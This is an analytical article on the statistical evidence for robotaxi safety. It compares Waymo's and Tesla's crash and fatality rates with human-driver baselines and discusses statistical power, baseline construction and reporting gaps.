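| What the driving has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
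| The fleet's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The chance of detecting a real difference is called statistical power, and high power takes a lot of data. With 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion, a study of a fleet that was really 20% better would find a significant difference only half the time. Smaller improvements take even more miles to detect, and a study would need 215 billion to detect a 5% reduction in deaths with 80% power.

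Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release and would need other kinds of evidence. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) added that nobody might be able to judge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them were already on the roads. The arithmetic still holds, but the fleets are much larger now. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove more than 15 million miles a month without a human driver.

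### Deaths in 271 million miles

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but the 1.09 is not the best baseline for them. It counts people killed, on all American roads including freeways. Waymo's comparison needs vehicles involved in fatal crashes, on the kinds of streets its taxis use. Teoh and colleagues provide a closer figure of 4,895 such vehicles in 222 billion miles of human driving, in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin areas and without freeways. That is about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At this rate, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would have been involved in about six fatal crashes:

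*4,895 ÷ 221,992 million × 271.3 million ≈ 6.0*

The Poisson formula then gives the chance that a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would do this well or better through luck.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Chance of this many or fewer at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 15% |

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, or less than 2.5% in each direction if they are testing for differences both ways. Zero or one fatal crash would be significant by either threshold, but two would not.

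At least two fatal crashes have involved Waymo vehicles. Waymo's figures include three crashes that caused serious injury or worse, two in the San Francisco area and one in the Phoenix area, and any fatal crash should be among them. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, reports that in January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph struck a line of cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo taxi waiting at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died.

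The other death was in Tempe, near Phoenix, in September 2025. In the federal filing reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, Waymo wrote that its taxi was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit the taxi's rear left corner. The rider fell into the path of another car and, as Understanding AI notes, died in hospital.

Neither taxi seems to have done anything wrong, but both crashes belong in the count because the human figure also includes every vehicle involved, regardless of fault. A third crash, in San Francisco, may have been fatal or may only have caused a serious injury. The total is therefore two or three fatal crashes, unless another is missing from Waymo's figures because of a missing police report.

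With two fatal crashes, Waymo's rate is about a third of the human one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 96% below the human rate to 21% above it. One more fatal crash would raise Waymo's rate to half the human one and widen the interval. Waymo has good evidence that its taxis are involved in fewer injury crashes, but does not yet have the same kind of evidence about deaths.

The test was also hard to pass. A fleet whose true rate of fatal crashes was half the human rate would have had only about a 20% chance of covering this distance with no more than one fatal crash. Even a fleet with a rate 80% below the human one would have failed about a third of the time. Failing to reach significance is therefore weak evidence that the taxis are no better than people.

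If the total is two and no more fatal crashes occur, the difference will become significant by the stricter test at about 328 million miles, less than four months' further driving at the pace of early 2026. A third fatal crash would raise the threshold to about 398 million miles. A third may already have happened, depending on which cities the comparison includes. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a death in Dallas in August 2026, after the cut-off for Waymo's figures and outside the areas they cover.

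The estimate of six expected fatal crashes is approximate. It is based on driving across whole urban areas between 2021 and 2024, while the taxis concentrate on certain districts and now also serve Atlanta. If the right figure for the streets they use were above 7.2, two fatal crashes would already be significantly fewer than expected.

### The smaller record limits the comparison

People sometimes object that 271 million miles is nothing beside the trillions that Americans drive each year. This matters much less than it seems to. For two independent counts, the uncertainty in the ratio of their rates depends on

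*1 ÷ (fleet's events) + 1 ÷ (baseline's events)*

Waymo's 64 crashes in the four cities contribute 1/64 to this sum, while the roughly 900,000 crashed vehicles in the human data contribute about a millionth. The uncertainty would therefore shrink by about two-thirds with ten times as many taxi miles, but barely change with ten times as much human data. The fatality comparison has the same imbalance, with two or three events in the Waymo data and 4,895 in the human data.

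Waymo tested this on an earlier set of its own figures, with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. It kept the human crash rate fixed and varied the number of human miles behind it. Beyond about 100 million human miles, additional miles made almost no difference to the confidence interval. Waymo's advantage would have been statistically significant even with 10 million.

Kalra and Paddock still had good reasons to treat the human rate as uncertain. Drivers leave many crashes unreported, and human driving changes over time. Deaths per 100 million miles, for example, fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. These are mostly errors of measurement and matching, which a larger sample doesn't remove. Even a baseline built from a trillion miles, with a tiny margin of error, can describe the wrong roads or the wrong year.

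### Testing many subgroups

Once a fleet has a few dozen crashes, it is natural to break them down by type, severity and city. Each comparison at the 5% level has a 5% chance of showing a difference when none exists. If 20 independent comparisons all involve no real difference, the chance that at least one looks significant is

*1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%*

Someone who searches enough subgroups will therefore find a crash type in which the cars seem especially good or bad. The Bonferroni correction is a simple safeguard that divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each result would need to have less than a 0.25% chance of arising by luck.

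Teoh and colleagues give confidence intervals for 17 breakdowns of Waymo's 64 crashes. Nine show a significant difference, all in Waymo's favour; chance alone would produce about one. All nine would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. The overall pattern is therefore not a result of searching through subgroups.

The other eight comparisons are easier to misread. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but that figure rested on three crashes, and its interval ran from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Three crashes were too few to show whether the taxis were better than human drivers around cyclists, worse or about the same. Waymo's later figures, which cover more than five times the distance but count only crashes with injuries, show nine involving cyclists where human drivers would have had 65.

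Checking the same comparison repeatedly causes a similar problem. Waymo updates its figures regularly, and an analyst who tested the fatality rate after every update and announced the first significant result would raise a false alarm more than 5% of the time. The usual protection is to choose the main outcome, and the amount of data to test it on, before looking at the results. Waymo says it publishes its baselines and methods in advance, and runs a comparison once a power calculation shows there are enough miles to detect a difference. It has already published a baseline for fatal crashes. If it also announced the mileage at which it will make that comparison, outsiders could tell that it hadn't waited for a favourable moment.

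## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Two research teams have compared Waymo's taxis with human drivers in San Francisco, and they disagree mainly about how often the human drivers crash. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimate 1.27. Both teams used police records and left out freeways. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* argues that dividing crashes by miles is not enough to make a comparison valid, because the result also depends on how researchers build the human baseline.

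### What has to match

Earlier safety devices were easier to assess because researchers could compare cars that had the device with similar cars that didn't. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that each driverless service has its own pattern of trips. The data on its crashes and miles also come from different sources than the data on human drivers, so researchers have to make the two sets comparable themselves.

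Where the cars drive greatly affects the comparison. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that on surface streets, drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. The same fleet could look excellent in one city and poor in the other when compared with a national average. Road type matters too, since 22% of the human crashes in the IIHS data happened on freeways, which Waymo's driverless taxis did not use at the time. A baseline should also cover similar vehicles and the same years, and account for unreported crashes.

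The two teams handled these points as follows.

| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Injury, airbag deployment, or serious injury or worse | Any crash that a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Unreported human crashes | Adds an estimate, for injury crashes only | Adds none, but drops minor taxi crashes |
| Place | Counties the taxis serve, weighted towards the streets they use | Whole urban areas |
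| Roads | No freeways | No freeways |
| Vehicles | Passenger vehicles | All vehicles, though passenger vehicles drive over 90% of urban miles |
| Period | Taxis to June 2026; human rates mainly from studies of 2024 and 2025 | 2021 to 2024 for both |
| Time of day | Not matched | Not matched |

*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) is the main guide to this work. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, and the checklist makes fifteen recommendations on a study's quality, openness and interpretation. Its authors came from Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, insurers and universities.

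Much of the checklist concerns matching the human and automated driving being compared. If a fleet drives much less on freeways than people do, researchers can analyse each type of road separately or calculate how many crashes people would have had with the fleet's mix of roads. If some bias is likely to remain, they should test other assumptions or choose the ones that make the automated cars look worse. Under the checklist, researchers should also specify which drivers, crashes and roads they are comparing, rather than ask only whether a system is safer than human drivers.

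Researchers who follow the checklist can still disagree. Teoh and Kidd of IIHS and Scanlon and Kusano of Waymo all helped write it, but their teams' baselines for San Francisco differ by a factor of five.

### Reweighting the human baseline

Even within one county, crash rates are generally higher in dense districts than in quiet ones. A taxi service goes where its customers are, which tends to be the dense districts. Waymo therefore adjusts the human baseline to reflect where its taxis drive. It divides the map into small cells, finds the human crash rate in each, and averages them according to the taxis' mileage:

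*reweighted human rate = sum over all cells of (cell's share of taxi miles × cell's human crash rate)*

Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair human baseline is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A fleet with 2.4 crashes per million miles is 50% below that baseline, but only 14% below the unadjusted one. The same method would lower the baseline for an operator that kept to quiet streets.

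An early use of this method, on about 20 million taxi miles, raised the human crash rates for San Francisco by 10% to 47%, depending on crash severity. Waymo publishes the human crashes, human miles and taxi miles for each cell, so outsiders can redo the calculation.

The adjustment does not cover time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. Waymo (2026) reports that human fatal crash rates rise sharply late at night and at weekends, and it has built human baselines for four areas that account for this. In the IIHS data, 41% of the taxis' crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If this is only because the taxis do more of their driving at night, the usual baseline is too low and understates their advantage. But the difference could also mean that the taxis perform less well in the dark. Mileage by hour would help distinguish these explanations.

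### Waymo's results

Over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, Waymo's taxis had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers. These overall rates combine results from five areas. The table below gives the injury-crash results for each area, and its last column multiplies the human rate by the taxis' mileage.

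| | Taxi miles (millions) | Taxis' injury crashes per million miles | Human rate | Difference | Crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | 180 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | 553 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | 167 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | 68 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | 56 |

The driverless taxis' crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does, so the size of their advantage in each city depends mostly on the human baseline. San Francisco accounts for 54% of all the injury crashes expected of human drivers, so an error in its baseline would noticeably distort the overall result.

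The taxis' advantage varies by type of crash. They had two single-vehicle crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 72, and seven injury crashes with pedestrians rather than 93. The difference was smaller for rear-end crashes, at 48%. Among crashes in which an airbag deployed, the taxis had nine head-on collisions against an expected 13, a difference that is not statistically significant.

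Waymo staff published an earlier version of this analysis in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles driven through January 2025. It found significantly lower rates of injury crashes, airbag crashes and crashes with a serious injury or worse than the human benchmarks. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less common, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common among the taxis.

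Reviewers could check the reasoning, but Waymo employees chose the baseline and the adjustments. A study by people with no stake in the company is a better test of whether those choices produced the result.

### The insurance institute's study

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering every company that filed reports. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. They excluded 239 because the incident took place off public roads, a person was driving, or they did not consider it a crash, as when the arm of a parking gate hit a car. They also excluded two incidents whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge, which left 736 crashes.

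The three researchers then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name on it. At least two had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements. They judged 80 crashes reportable and another 79 possibly reportable, together 22% of the total. They counted the doubtful cases as reportable, which makes the automated cars look less safe. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo taxi with no human driver.

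That gave Waymo 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer.

The result depends heavily on the judgement about reporting. Waymo's driverless taxis were in 372 of the 736 crashes. Counting all 372 would give a rate of about 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers felt sure about would give 0.5, which is 88% below the human rate.

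Still, the conclusion would be reversed only if the researchers had wrongly rejected at least 139 of the 308 crashes they left out, because the taxis would have had about 203 reportable crashes at the human rate. Police involvement offers some evidence of how often they were wrong. Federal records mention it in 68% of the crashes the researchers judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of those they rejected. Adding back 16% of Waymo's rejected crashes would raise its rate to about 2.3, still 44% below the human rate.

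The results varied by city:

| | Taxi crashes | Taxis' crashes per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Austin's two crashes are too few to show whether the taxis crash less often than human drivers. San Francisco's 25 are just enough for a statistically significant difference, with a confidence interval from 4% to 58% below the human rate. The Phoenix result may slightly overstate the taxis' advantage, because Arizona has a low damage threshold for police reports and its human figures probably include some crashes that the researchers would have excluded for a taxi.

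Splitting the 64 crashes by type gives some clear results and several inconclusive ones:

| Crash type | Taxi crashes | Difference from human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | −91% | −98% to −63% |
| Taxi was hit from behind | 13 | −40% | −65% to +3% |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | −61% | −74% to −41% |
| Sideswipe | 9 | −77% | −88% to −55% |
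| Single vehicle | 4 | −85% | −94% to −60% |
| Head-on | 3 | −55% | −86% to +38% |
| Pedestrian | 1 | −76% | −97% to +69% |
| Cyclist | 3 | +19% | −62% to +269% |

The driverless taxis clearly ran into other vehicles less often than human drivers do. The evidence that other drivers ran into the taxis less often than into human-driven cars is weaker, because the uncertainty interval narrowly includes the possibility of no difference. The results for head-on, pedestrian and cyclist crashes are inconclusive.

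The IIHS researchers found an injury crash rate 81% below the human one, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The agreement is reassuring, although the underlying rates were very different. IIHS compared 0.28 for driverless cars with 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo compared 0.67 with 3.77. Jang's study of crash types, which needs no mileage data, also suggests that driverless cars are safer. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

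### Why the San Francisco baselines differ

Part of the gap between 6.71 and 1.27 comes from Waymo's 1.47-fold adjustment for unreported injury crashes, which the IIHS researchers don't make. Removing that adjustment from Waymo's figures gives a useful comparison across all four cities.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Waymo, without unreported crashes | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
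| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, either this adjustment accounts for nearly all of the difference or the other differences cancel out. In San Francisco, a difference of a factor of 3.6 remains after the adjustment.

Different definitions of an injury cannot explain the rest of the difference. Without the adjustment, Waymo's estimate of the human injury-crash rate is 4.56, nearly twice the 2.40 that Teoh and colleagues found for all police-reported crashes in their San Francisco area, including those that injured no one. The two teams must be describing different driving or measuring the miles differently.

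Geography is probably the main reason. During the IIHS study period, Waymo's taxis operated roughly within San Francisco County. The IIHS baseline covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay, where much of the driving is likely to be easier. Waymo's baseline starts from the counties its taxis serve and then gives more weight to the busiest districts. If this reweighting still raises the rate by 10% to 47%, as it did in the early application, the choice of area and all other differences account for the remaining factor of about 2.4 to 3.3.

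Some of the remainder may come from errors in the data. The official estimate of human mileage in the San Francisco area rose by 29% between 2023 and 2024, while the number of injury crashes hardly changed. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in how the state reports mileage. Leaving out 2024 would raise their baseline from 1.27 to about 1.40. Many California crash records also lacked map coordinates, so the researchers matched them by city and region name and may have missed some.

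The taxis' injury rate depends on how an injury is defined. Waymo counts any alleged injury, however minor. The IIHS team generally excluded a crash if someone complained of pain but left the scene, reasoning that a person would probably not have reported it. The team found five injury crashes in 16 million taxi miles in San Francisco, or 0.31 per million miles, compared with 0.67 in Waymo's longer record.

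The effect on the estimated advantage depends on which figures go together:

| Taxis' injury crashes in San Francisco | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's count, 0.67 | Waymo's, 6.71 | −90% |
| Waymo's count, 0.67 | Waymo's without unreported crashes, 4.56 | −85% |
| Waymo's count, 0.67 | IIHS, plus unreported crashes, 1.87 | −64% |
| Waymo's count, 0.67 | IIHS, 1.27 | −47% |
| IIHS count, 0.31 | IIHS, 1.27 | −75% |

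The 47% estimate is unfair because it compares every alleged injury involving a driverless taxi with only the human drivers' crashes that were reported to police. The two teams' own results, 90% and 75%, are much closer together than their baselines because each team treated the taxis and the human drivers in a broadly consistent way.

Waymo's baseline is better for judging its driving in San Francisco, because it describes the streets the taxis use. But it requires more modelling, and a reader who distrusts the model can treat 64% as a cautious estimate. Using the IIHS baseline for San Francisco, with unreported crashes added, would lower Waymo's overall advantage across the five cities from 82% to about 71%.

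Waymo says its taxis have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. With the lower San Francisco baseline for human drivers, the estimate falls to about 440. The taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers under either baseline, but the number of crashes they have prevented is much less certain.

### Which human driver to use

The average driver is the right comparison for estimating how Waymo's taxis affect road safety today, since the taxis replace some of the driving people do now. But as Teoh and colleagues note, crashing less often than people doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe", and a careful passenger might reasonably want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

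Nobody has data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated directly. If they had half as many injury crashes per mile as average drivers, Waymo's taxis would have about 64% fewer than they do. If they had a quarter as many, the taxis would have about 29% fewer. To match the taxis, they would need a rate 82% below the average. Under the first assumption, using the lower San Francisco baseline would reduce the 64% difference to about 41%. Waymo's taxis therefore probably have fewer injury crashes than careful drivers too, but by a smaller and much less certain margin.

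Newer cars also tend to have better safety features, so part of the taxis' advantage might come from the vehicle rather than the software. The reinsurance company Swiss Re examined this with Waymo, using claims that other people made against a vehicle's insurance. By Waymo's account, the first of their studies covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer claims for property damage than for human drivers, and no claims for bodily injury. A later study covered about 25 million miles and added a baseline for cars from model years 2018 to 2021:

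| Waymo's claims compared with | Property damage | Bodily injury |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven vehicles | −88% | −92% |
| Recent human-driven vehicles | −86% | −90% |

These results imply that recent cars have about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the whole human-driven fleet, which is much too small a difference to explain Waymo's lower claim rates.

The claims data also measure something somewhat different from the crash counts. A liability claim usually means that someone holds the driver responsible, so a taxi that other road users often hit would not necessarily have many claims against it. The results therefore suggest that Waymo's taxis seldom cause harm for which others hold them responsible. However, insurance records are harder for outsiders to obtain than police records, and Waymo staff co-wrote both studies.

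Professional drivers are another possible baseline, since they do the same job on the same streets. Cruise worked with General Motors and two university research centres to measure the crash rate of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco from 2016 to 2018, excluding roads with speed limits above 35 mph. They recorded crashes in fleets of monitored cars, so the count did not rely on drivers calling the police. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also used ride-hail data, and found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. Waymo says that no public source gives both crashes and mileage for these drivers across a wide range of crash severities. Without one, comparisons with professional drivers will depend on old or private data.

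### Adjusting for empty taxis

A human-driven car always has someone inside who could get hurt, but 31 of the 64 taxis in the IIHS study were empty. Of the empty taxis' crashes, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% of the occupied taxis' crashes. If the empty taxis' crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, about 29 crashes would have involved an injury or unknown severity, instead of 21. Raising Waymo's injury rate by the same proportion would reduce its advantage over human drivers from 82% to about 75%.

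This is a rough correction, because the numbers are small. It does suggest that empty seats explain only a modest part of the difference.

Whether to make the correction depends on what the figure is for. Someone judging the quality of the driving should make it. For public health, Teoh and colleagues note that exposing fewer people to injury is a real benefit, though it could shrink or disappear if robotaxis add traffic.

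Waymo replies that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. By its own injury figures, its taxis would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced to reach that point. This reasoning applies only to trips people would otherwise have made by car, because a taxi ride that replaces a train journey adds some crash risk however well the taxi drives.

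### What the critics dispute

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, used the federal crash reports in a much less favourable study of driverless car companies, published in 2024. Scanlon and colleagues object that it combined driving with and without a person behind the wheel, and that supervised driving gives only limited evidence about driverless cars. The objection is fair, but it does not by itself refute an unfavourable finding, because a supervisor who can take over should prevent some crashes, which would make the software look better than it is.

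There is now far more driverless mileage, and IIHS researchers with no stake in Waymo found a large advantage for its cars after removing minor incidents. This evidence covers only Waymo. Cruise's taxis were in 41 of the crashes that the IIHS team judged reportable or possibly reportable, but without mileage figures the researchers could not tell whether that record was good or bad.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects mainly to the conclusions people draw from the crash statistics, rather than to the calculations. He argues that driverless cars have not driven enough miles to show how their death rate compares with that of human drivers, that a good average can hide added risk to particular groups, and that a computer driver should meet the standard of care expected of a competent person in each situation. Waymo accepts the first point. On the second,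 it can cite its rates of injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each of which is at least 82% lower than the rate for human drivers. But these categories are too broad to reveal a problem confined to, say, children near schools.

Comparing crash rates cannot resolve Koopman's point about the standard of care. Federal investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. To decide whether a careful driver would have avoided the child, they have to reconstruct what the car's sensors could have detected and how soon the car could have stopped.

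## When operators withhold mileage or crash details

When IIHS studied robotaxi crashes, Waymo was the only major operator that published its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Researchers had a list of the other companies' crashes but couldn't calculate crash rates without their mileage. If a company also withholds its account of each crash, outsiders can't tell whether its car drove into a fence or was hit by someone else at a red light.

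Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, had both problems for most of its first year.

### "Four to eight times" the human rate

By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes since the service opened in late June 2025, over an estimated 800,000 miles. That is 17.5 crashes per million miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, compared this with two figures for human drivers:

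| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | Crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor collisions, from Tesla's own safety reports | 229,000 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Crashes, attributed to NHTSA | 500,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 |

The arithmetic is right, but the larger multiple, 8.8, compares different measures. Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, used the same 500,000 miles a month earlier and described it as the distance per police-reported crash, while Tesla's 14 crashes include much more minor ones. The 500,000-mile figure also appears to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles, since police recorded about one crash per 540,000 miles nationally in 2022. Counting crashed vehicles instead gives 3.3 per million miles and reduces the multiple to 5.3.

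Human drivers also have many crashes that police never hear about. If 60% go unreported, as Blincoe and colleagues estimate for crashes with only property damage, people would have had about 6.6 crashes over the same distance, and Tesla's multiple would fall to 2.1. Even that may be too high, because some of the 14 were contacts so slight that estimates of human crashes probably don't include them. The smaller multiple of four is likewise fair only if Tesla's "minor collisions" include bumps at 1 or 2 mph.

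The mileage is uncertain too. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) notes that Electrek extrapolated the 800,000 miles from Tesla's earnings data and that Tesla never confirmed the figure. Gioino put the total at 700,000 miles by November 2025, while Electrek had earlier read a total of roughly 500,000 off a Tesla chart for the same month. If the lower figure was right and the fleet then added 100,000 miles, the multiple rises from 2.1 to 2.8. But Gioino's 700,000 are *paid* miles. If the estimate leaves out driving between rides, the real crash rate was lower, because the 14 crashes include some with no passenger in the car.

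The definitions matter more here than chance does, even though fourteen crashes is a small count. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 29 crashes per million miles, so chance alone can't explain a rate of 17.5 if the human rate is 2 or 4.4.

In all 14 crashes, a Tesla employee was in the car as a safety monitor and had access to some of the controls. Monitors presumably prevented some crashes, so the software might have done worse alone. A monitor could also be hurt in a car that would otherwise have been empty. The rate is therefore for a supervised service and isn't comparable with Waymo's driverless record.

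### If only 22% were police-reportable

IIHS judged that 22% of the 2021–2024 crashes in its study, which came from all the companies that filed reports, were or might be police-reportable. If the same share applied to Tesla, it would have had about three such crashes, or 3.9 per million miles. IIHS estimates the rate for human drivers at 3.48 in Austin and 4.06 across its four cities. On that assumption, Tesla's supervised cars crashed about as often as human drivers do.

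This is only a sensitivity test, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumed share:

| Share of the 14 that were police-reportable | Crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | half the rate |
| 22% | 3.9 | 11% higher |
| 50% | 8.8 | 2.5 times |
| 100% | 17.5 | 5 times |

Even if the share were exactly right, three crashes would be consistent with a crash rate anywhere from about a fifth of the human rate to three times it.

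Tesla can reasonably be expected to have a higher share because its service opened just after NHTSA relaxed the Standing General Order in June 2025. Companies no longer had to report some of the most trivial bumps, so the crashes they still had to report should be more serious on average.

The data don't clearly show this happening. Jang's totals imply that about 20% of the reported crashes from 2025 and 2026 met the police-reportable rubric, down from 36% in 2021–2024. The share with an airbag deployment or at least a suspected minor injury hardly changed, at 13% and 12%. The later group includes several months under the old rule, and the mix of operators may have changed, so we can't tell from these figures what share to use for Tesla. Reading the crash descriptions would be a better way to find out, but Tesla had hidden them.

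### What the redacted narratives showed

Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to redact every crash narrative, marking each as confidential business information. It argued that competitors could use the narratives to assess its progress. In May 2026 it filed new versions with the text restored. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces the restored narratives, which cover crashes from July 2025 to March 2026.

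In eight of the 17 crashes, another road user ran into the Tesla, usually while it was stopped. In another eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a metal chain, an electrical pole or the side of a parked tow truck. The remaining crash involved a dog, which ran off afterwards. Two people had minor injuries, and one of them went to hospital.

The narratives corrected some guesses based on the redacted reports. Gioino had called one crash "perhaps most damning" because the car hit a fixed object at 17 mph while driving straight. According to Tesla, uneven pavement had punctured a tyre, and the flat tyre touched a curb as the car pulled over. Gioino also described a car turning right into an SUV at 2 mph, but in the narrative, the SUV hit the Tesla from behind. Tesla had first filed that crash as property damage only, then amended the report to add that someone had gone to hospital.

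Other accounts were less favorable to the service. In two crashes, the car had stopped and the monitor had asked for help. A remote operator then took control and drove the car into a fence in the first crash and a construction barricade in the second. Readers could not have learned of the remote operator's role from a table of speeds and objects. These crashes count against the service, which relied on remote operators when the software got stuck, even if they don't count against the software.

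The first 14 narratives provide a rough check on the 22%. The two injury crashes are the most likely to qualify for a police report, and perhaps four others are arguable, including one in which a bus sideswiped the car and one in which a trailer hitch caught its mirror. Two to six reportable crashes would mean 2.5 to 7.5 per million miles, or from 28% below the human rate in Austin to about twice it. That is much less alarming than eight times, but it doesn't show that the supervised cars were as safe as human drivers. Because the operator wrote all the narratives, police reports or video would be a useful check.

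### Tesla's driverless record so far

Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026, at first moving them to a car that followed behind. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's AI chief made that claim in July, when the unsupervised fleet had driven more than 380,000 miles. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) objects that government documents listed at least 17 incidents, but those were the 17 crashes with a monitor aboard, so they are not part of the 380,000 miles. The problem with Tesla's claim is that "notable" could mean almost anything.

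The latest detailed count comes from a newsletter critical of Tesla. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal data since July 2025, 19 with monitors and 24 without. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, also counts more than 40. The driverless fleet had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, so its 24 reported crashes amount to about 12 per million miles.

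Tesla's reported driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but its mileage rose faster. Tesla passed 1 million driverless miles around September 3 and had driven nearly another million by the end of the month, so about 18 of the crashes fell in the first million miles and about six in the second. These figures don't support Motorhead's argument that the rise in monthly crashes shows the cars are getting less safe. Some September crashes may be missing because companies file late or revise their reports, so it is also too early to say the cars are getting safer.

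Tesla's rate of 12 reported crashes per million miles, compared with about 7.4 for Waymo's driverless taxis in the IIHS data, is a reason to look closely at Tesla's record but not enough to rank the two companies. The gap looks worse because Waymo's figure dates from when companies had to report even the smallest bump, while Tesla reported under a looser rule. But IIHS removed incidents that were not really crashes, Tesla's filings include potholes, and the two fleets drove in different places.

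In October 2026, Tesla began publishing its driverless mileage every week. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports 558,000 miles across all of Tesla's markets in its best week to that point. According to DoNews' machine-written brief *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), Tesla's first driverless safety report claimed no injuries in about 3.1 million miles to October 18, compared with nine injury crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance.

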